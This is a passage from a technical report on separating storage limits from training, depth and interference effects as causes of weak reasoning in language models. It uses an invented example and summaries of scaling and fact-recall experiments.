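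### Training new models

The fifth test varies model size and the training signal separately. It takes at least four models: a small and a large one trained on the original data, and a small and a large one trained on better data. The better data might include more varied practice with the same facts, but it should not add many new facts, because these would also take up storage.

The last test moves stored facts to an external table, as Engram does, and retrains the model from scratch. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) offers a useful design for this. It studies models with 30 million to 3 billion weights that can look up text in a separate store, and it varies model size, the amount of training text and store size independently. A table can also free layers and attention for other work, so a gain would not prove that facts had crowded out rules.

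The table below shows how the score should change if only one explanation is true. The fourth row gives the share of the storage ceiling instead of a score.

| Test | Too little storage | Interference | Weak training signal | Too few computing steps | Test demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | Rises if facts were missing | Little change | Rises if facts were missing | May rise, with fewer lookups | No change |
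| Written steps, ample output | Little change, except on multi-hop questions | May rise | Little change | Rises | Rises if answers were too long |
| Minimal adapter | No change | May rise slightly | Rises only if the model had the procedure but rarely used it | Rises if reasoning gets longer | Rises |
| Share of the ceiling | Near or above 100% | Any | Any | Any | Any |
| More weights, same data | Rises | Rises if the model is wider | Little change | Rises if the model is deeper | May rise |
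| Better data, same size | Little change | May rise | Rises | Little change | Rises if the data includes the format |
| Facts in an external table | Rises | May rise | No change | Rises if layers become free | No change |

Putting the facts in the prompt should give the same result whether a model's weights are full or its training signal was weak, and the same is often true of adding an adapter. Varying model size and training data separately can distinguish the two causes. Interference and a shortage of computing steps are harder to tell apart. One way to separate them is to widen the model without adding layers, and another is to run the same layers again, as looped models do.

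### An invented example

Suppose a model with 1 million parameters scores 40% on a reasoning test (all numbers here are invented). Training it on random answers shows that it can store at most 2 bits per parameter, or 2 million bits in total. The facts and rules for the test require 0.4 million bits, a fifth of that total.

The task would fit easily on its own, but the model's training text also contains unrelated facts. If these take 1 million bits, the total is 1.4 million and everything still fits. If they take 1.8 million, the total is 2.2 million, and the model has to leave out at least 0.2 million bits.

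The evaluator now trains a second size, with 4 million parameters and the same number of layers. Both sizes train once on the original data and once on data with ten times as many practice problems about the same facts. These are four patterns that the scores might show:

| Likely cause | 1 million, original data | 1 million, more practice | 4 million, original data | 4 million, more practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
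| Storage | 40% | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Training signal | 40% | 79% | 43% | 82% |
| Both, and the model needs both remedies | 40% | 46% | 47% | 85% |
| Both, and either remedy is enough | 40% | 76% | 77% | 83% |

The first pattern supports a storage limit only if the unrelated facts take about 1.8 million bits. If they take 1 million, the small model had 0.6 million bits to spare, so the larger model must have done better for another reason, such as its greater width. The evaluator can check by removing 0.8 million bits of unrelated facts from the small model's training text and repeating the remaining ones to keep the text the same length. The score should rise from 40% to nearly 80% if storage was the limit, but change much less if width was.

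In the last pattern, the small model has enough capacity for the task but needs more training to learn it, while the larger model learns it from the original data. The failure can't be attributed to storage or training alone, because either more training or a larger model can fix it.

### Size and data in real experiments

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a larger grid of this kind. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about 250 invented people with ten relations each, and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The smallest training set had 4,000 questions, and larger sets added different questions instead of repeating the same ones. The table shows accuracy on new questions.

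| Model | Three hops, 4,000 questions | Three hops, 8,000 | Three hops, 20,000 | Four hops, 20,000 | Four hops, 40,000 | Four hops, 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.7% | 12.6% | 99.9% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 5.6% | 13.9% | 99.9% | 8.0% | 10.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 6.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 7.9% | 11.0% | 99.6% |

This result matches the pattern of a training limit almost exactly. GPT-2 large has about six times as many weights as GPT-2 small, yet it failed on the same small training sets. The facts take less than 15,000 bits in total, while even GPT-2 small could hold more than 200 million bits at 2 bits per weight. The experiment therefore shows a training limit in models with plenty of spare storage, but it cannot show what happens in a model that is nearly full.

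Yao and colleagues traced the need for data to the number of ways relations can combine. With ten relations, a four-hop question can combine them in 10,000 ways. In a larger set with 20 relations, they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, and the model then learned four-hop questions from the smallest training set. Training on shorter questions first also reduced the data the models needed.

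Depth mattered once the models had enough data. On four-hop questions, networks with two, three, four and five layers scored 25%, 38%, 83% and 95%. The facts would have fitted easily into either the two-layer or the five-layer network, so storage doesn't explain the gap between their scores, even though the deeper network has more weights.

For language models trained on ordinary text, the best-known comparison is in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025). It used questions about knowledge and programming tasks, the latter as a stand-in for reasoning, to test models with 40 million to 8 billion weights, trained at nine compute budgets. Training a model with P weights on T tokens takes about 6 × P × T operations, so at a fixed budget, a model twice as large gets half as much text. For example, the smallest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, is enough to train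 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens, or 200 million weights on 5 billion tokens.

At each compute budget, Roberts and colleagues looked for the model size that gave the best predictions of the correct answers. The best size for knowledge questions was larger than the general optimum, while programming did better with fewer weights and more text. The training mix, which had about 58% knowledge-rich text and 20% code, could have caused this difference, so they varied the share of knowledge from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%. A larger share of relevant text raised the best model size for both skills. But when the shares were equal, the best size was still larger for knowledge than for programming.

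Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, which fits the difference between facts and procedures that Li found. However, with a fixed compute budget, larger models train on less data. Knowledge questions might favour larger models because small ones have run out of storage, or because larger ones need fewer mentions to learn a fact. Roberts and colleagues also varied the training mix only at the smallest budget, and programming requires remembering many function names as well as reasoning.

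A later analysis suggests that reasoning tests differ in whether scores depend more on training text or model size. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a statistical model to the scores of 285 language models on 12 benchmarks. For the ability that MATH measures, the coefficient was 0.774 for training tokens and 0.432 for model size, so doubling the training text would help about 1.8 times as much as doubling the size. For BBH, the coefficient for size was larger, at 0.656 compared with 0.445 for tokens, but the standard errors are large enough that the two effects could be equal.

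These estimates come from models trained by different developers, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled grid. Developers who use more text may also use better text, with more mathematics. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that knowledge kept improving as models grew, while most of the reasoning gains came between 1 and 8 billion weights. It attributes those gains largely to less overthinking, a change that is hard to explain by storage capacity.

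### When an adapter only seemed full

The main experiment of Liu and colleagues shows how easily a training problem can pass for a storage limit. They wanted to add facts to a released model without changing its file. The file stores each weight in 4 bits, so every value within a certain interval rounds to the same stored value. Their method moves each weight within its interval:

w′ = w + M × tanh(s × z)

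Here w is the released weight, M is its distance from the nearer edge of the interval, z comes from a trainable adapter, and s is a fixed number. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the new weight w′ cannot leave the interval. For Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights, the adapter had 69.7 million trainable parameters.

Liu and colleagues used it to train the model on invented biographies with 21.7 bits of information each. A model that had learned the possible answers but not which answer belonged to which person would score 6.5%.

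| Facts presented | Recall | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66.7% | 667 |
| 3,000 | 61.4% | 1,843 |
| 10,000 | 35.4% | 3,538 |
| 30,000 | 3.7% | 1,106 |

At 2 bits per trainable number, the adapter could hold 139 million bits, far more than the 217,000 bits in 10,000 facts. In most versions of the experiment with 10,000 facts, it stored only 0.0006 to 0.003 bits per trainable number. The apparent limit of around 3,500 facts in these results therefore doesn't seem to come from a lack of storage.

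The problem was the tanh function, which is almost flat when its output is close to −1 or 1. With 10,000 facts, 78% of the outputs had an absolute value above 0.99. The slope of tanh at those values is less than 2% of its maximum, so the optimiser, which adjusts the trainable numbers, could hardly change those outputs. Liu and colleagues tried four remedies that kept the same intervals, such as reducing s from 40 to 10. Recall rose from 22–24% to 36–39%.

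That gain is less convincing than it looks, because the unmodified method had scored 35.4% in the earlier run. Another result is much stronger. When the researchers presented each fact in four wordings and four times as often, the same adapter recalled 91.7% of the 10,000 facts, so it had room for them. The four wordings without the extra repetitions gave only 31.1%, so most of the improvement came from more training.

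Liu and colleagues doubled the adapter's size three times, and recall rose from 31% to 44%, then fell to 24% and 13%. The larger adapters were harder to train with the settings used, but an evaluator who varied only the size could have concluded that extra storage was irrelevant or even harmful.

The experiment measures recall of facts, not reasoning, but any measured ceiling is only a lower bound on a network's capacity, since a better training method may reveal more.

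### What else changes with size

More weights can also help a model learn something that a smaller one had room for. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this with a simplified network that learns several tasks at once. In their theory, a network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility:

u = π × λ

π is the share of training examples that belong to the task, and λ is how much of the task's error the feature removes. Suppose a rare task makes up 0.1% of the examples and its main feature has λ = 1, which gives a utility of 0.001. A minor feature of a task that makes up half of the examples, with λ = 0.01, has a utility of 0.005. A narrow network will learn the minor detail of the common task first and may never learn the rare one. A wider network can learn both, but showing the rare task six times as often would also move its main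 feature ahead.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with examples of an invented task. The models had to compare two tokens by their positions in a hidden order of 100 tokens. Storing that order takes about 525 bits, so even the smallest model had room for it many thousands of times over. Larger models could still learn the task when its examples appeared much less often in the training text than smaller models needed.

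The spacing of the examples mattered too. The models learned less when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, although the total was the same. Before the next examples arrived, updates from the other text tended to undo what small models had learned about the task. Huang and colleagues call this interference, but here the term refers to a conflict between training updates, not an error in reading overlapping features.

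The last row of the invented example shows this case, where either remedy is enough. If a small model learns the task once it sees examples more often, it had enough room for the task, even though a larger model would have learned it without that change.

The evaluator can also compare models of different sizes at the same prediction loss, for instance by stopping the larger one early. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have similar abilities whatever their size, as long as the mix of training data stays the same. If a small and a large model score equally at the same loss, the larger one probably has no advantage in reasoning apart from any that comes with lower loss. This check works only if the small model can reach the loss being compared, and Huang and colleagues argue that it can never reach some losses, however much data it gets.

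Training length also affects the comparison. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, a later version of their work on knowledge graphs, found that longer training reduced the smallest model size that could reach the best score, until that size levelled off. A short training run can therefore make a network look too small. They compare each network's best checkpoint instead of its last one to keep overfitting from making large networks look worse.

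Finally, a test that is much too hard or much too easy can hide the effect of model size. With 4,000 training questions, all three of Yao's models scored about 6% on three-hop questions, and with 20,000 they all scored nearly 100%. Either result alone would suggest that size makes no difference. With 8,000, GPT-2 large scored 22.0% and GPT-2 small 12.6%, so size may have helped a little. But Yao and colleagues trained each of the larger models only once per setting, and in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, two runs with identical settings differed by 6.4 points, so it would take several runs of each model to attribute a nine-point gap to size.
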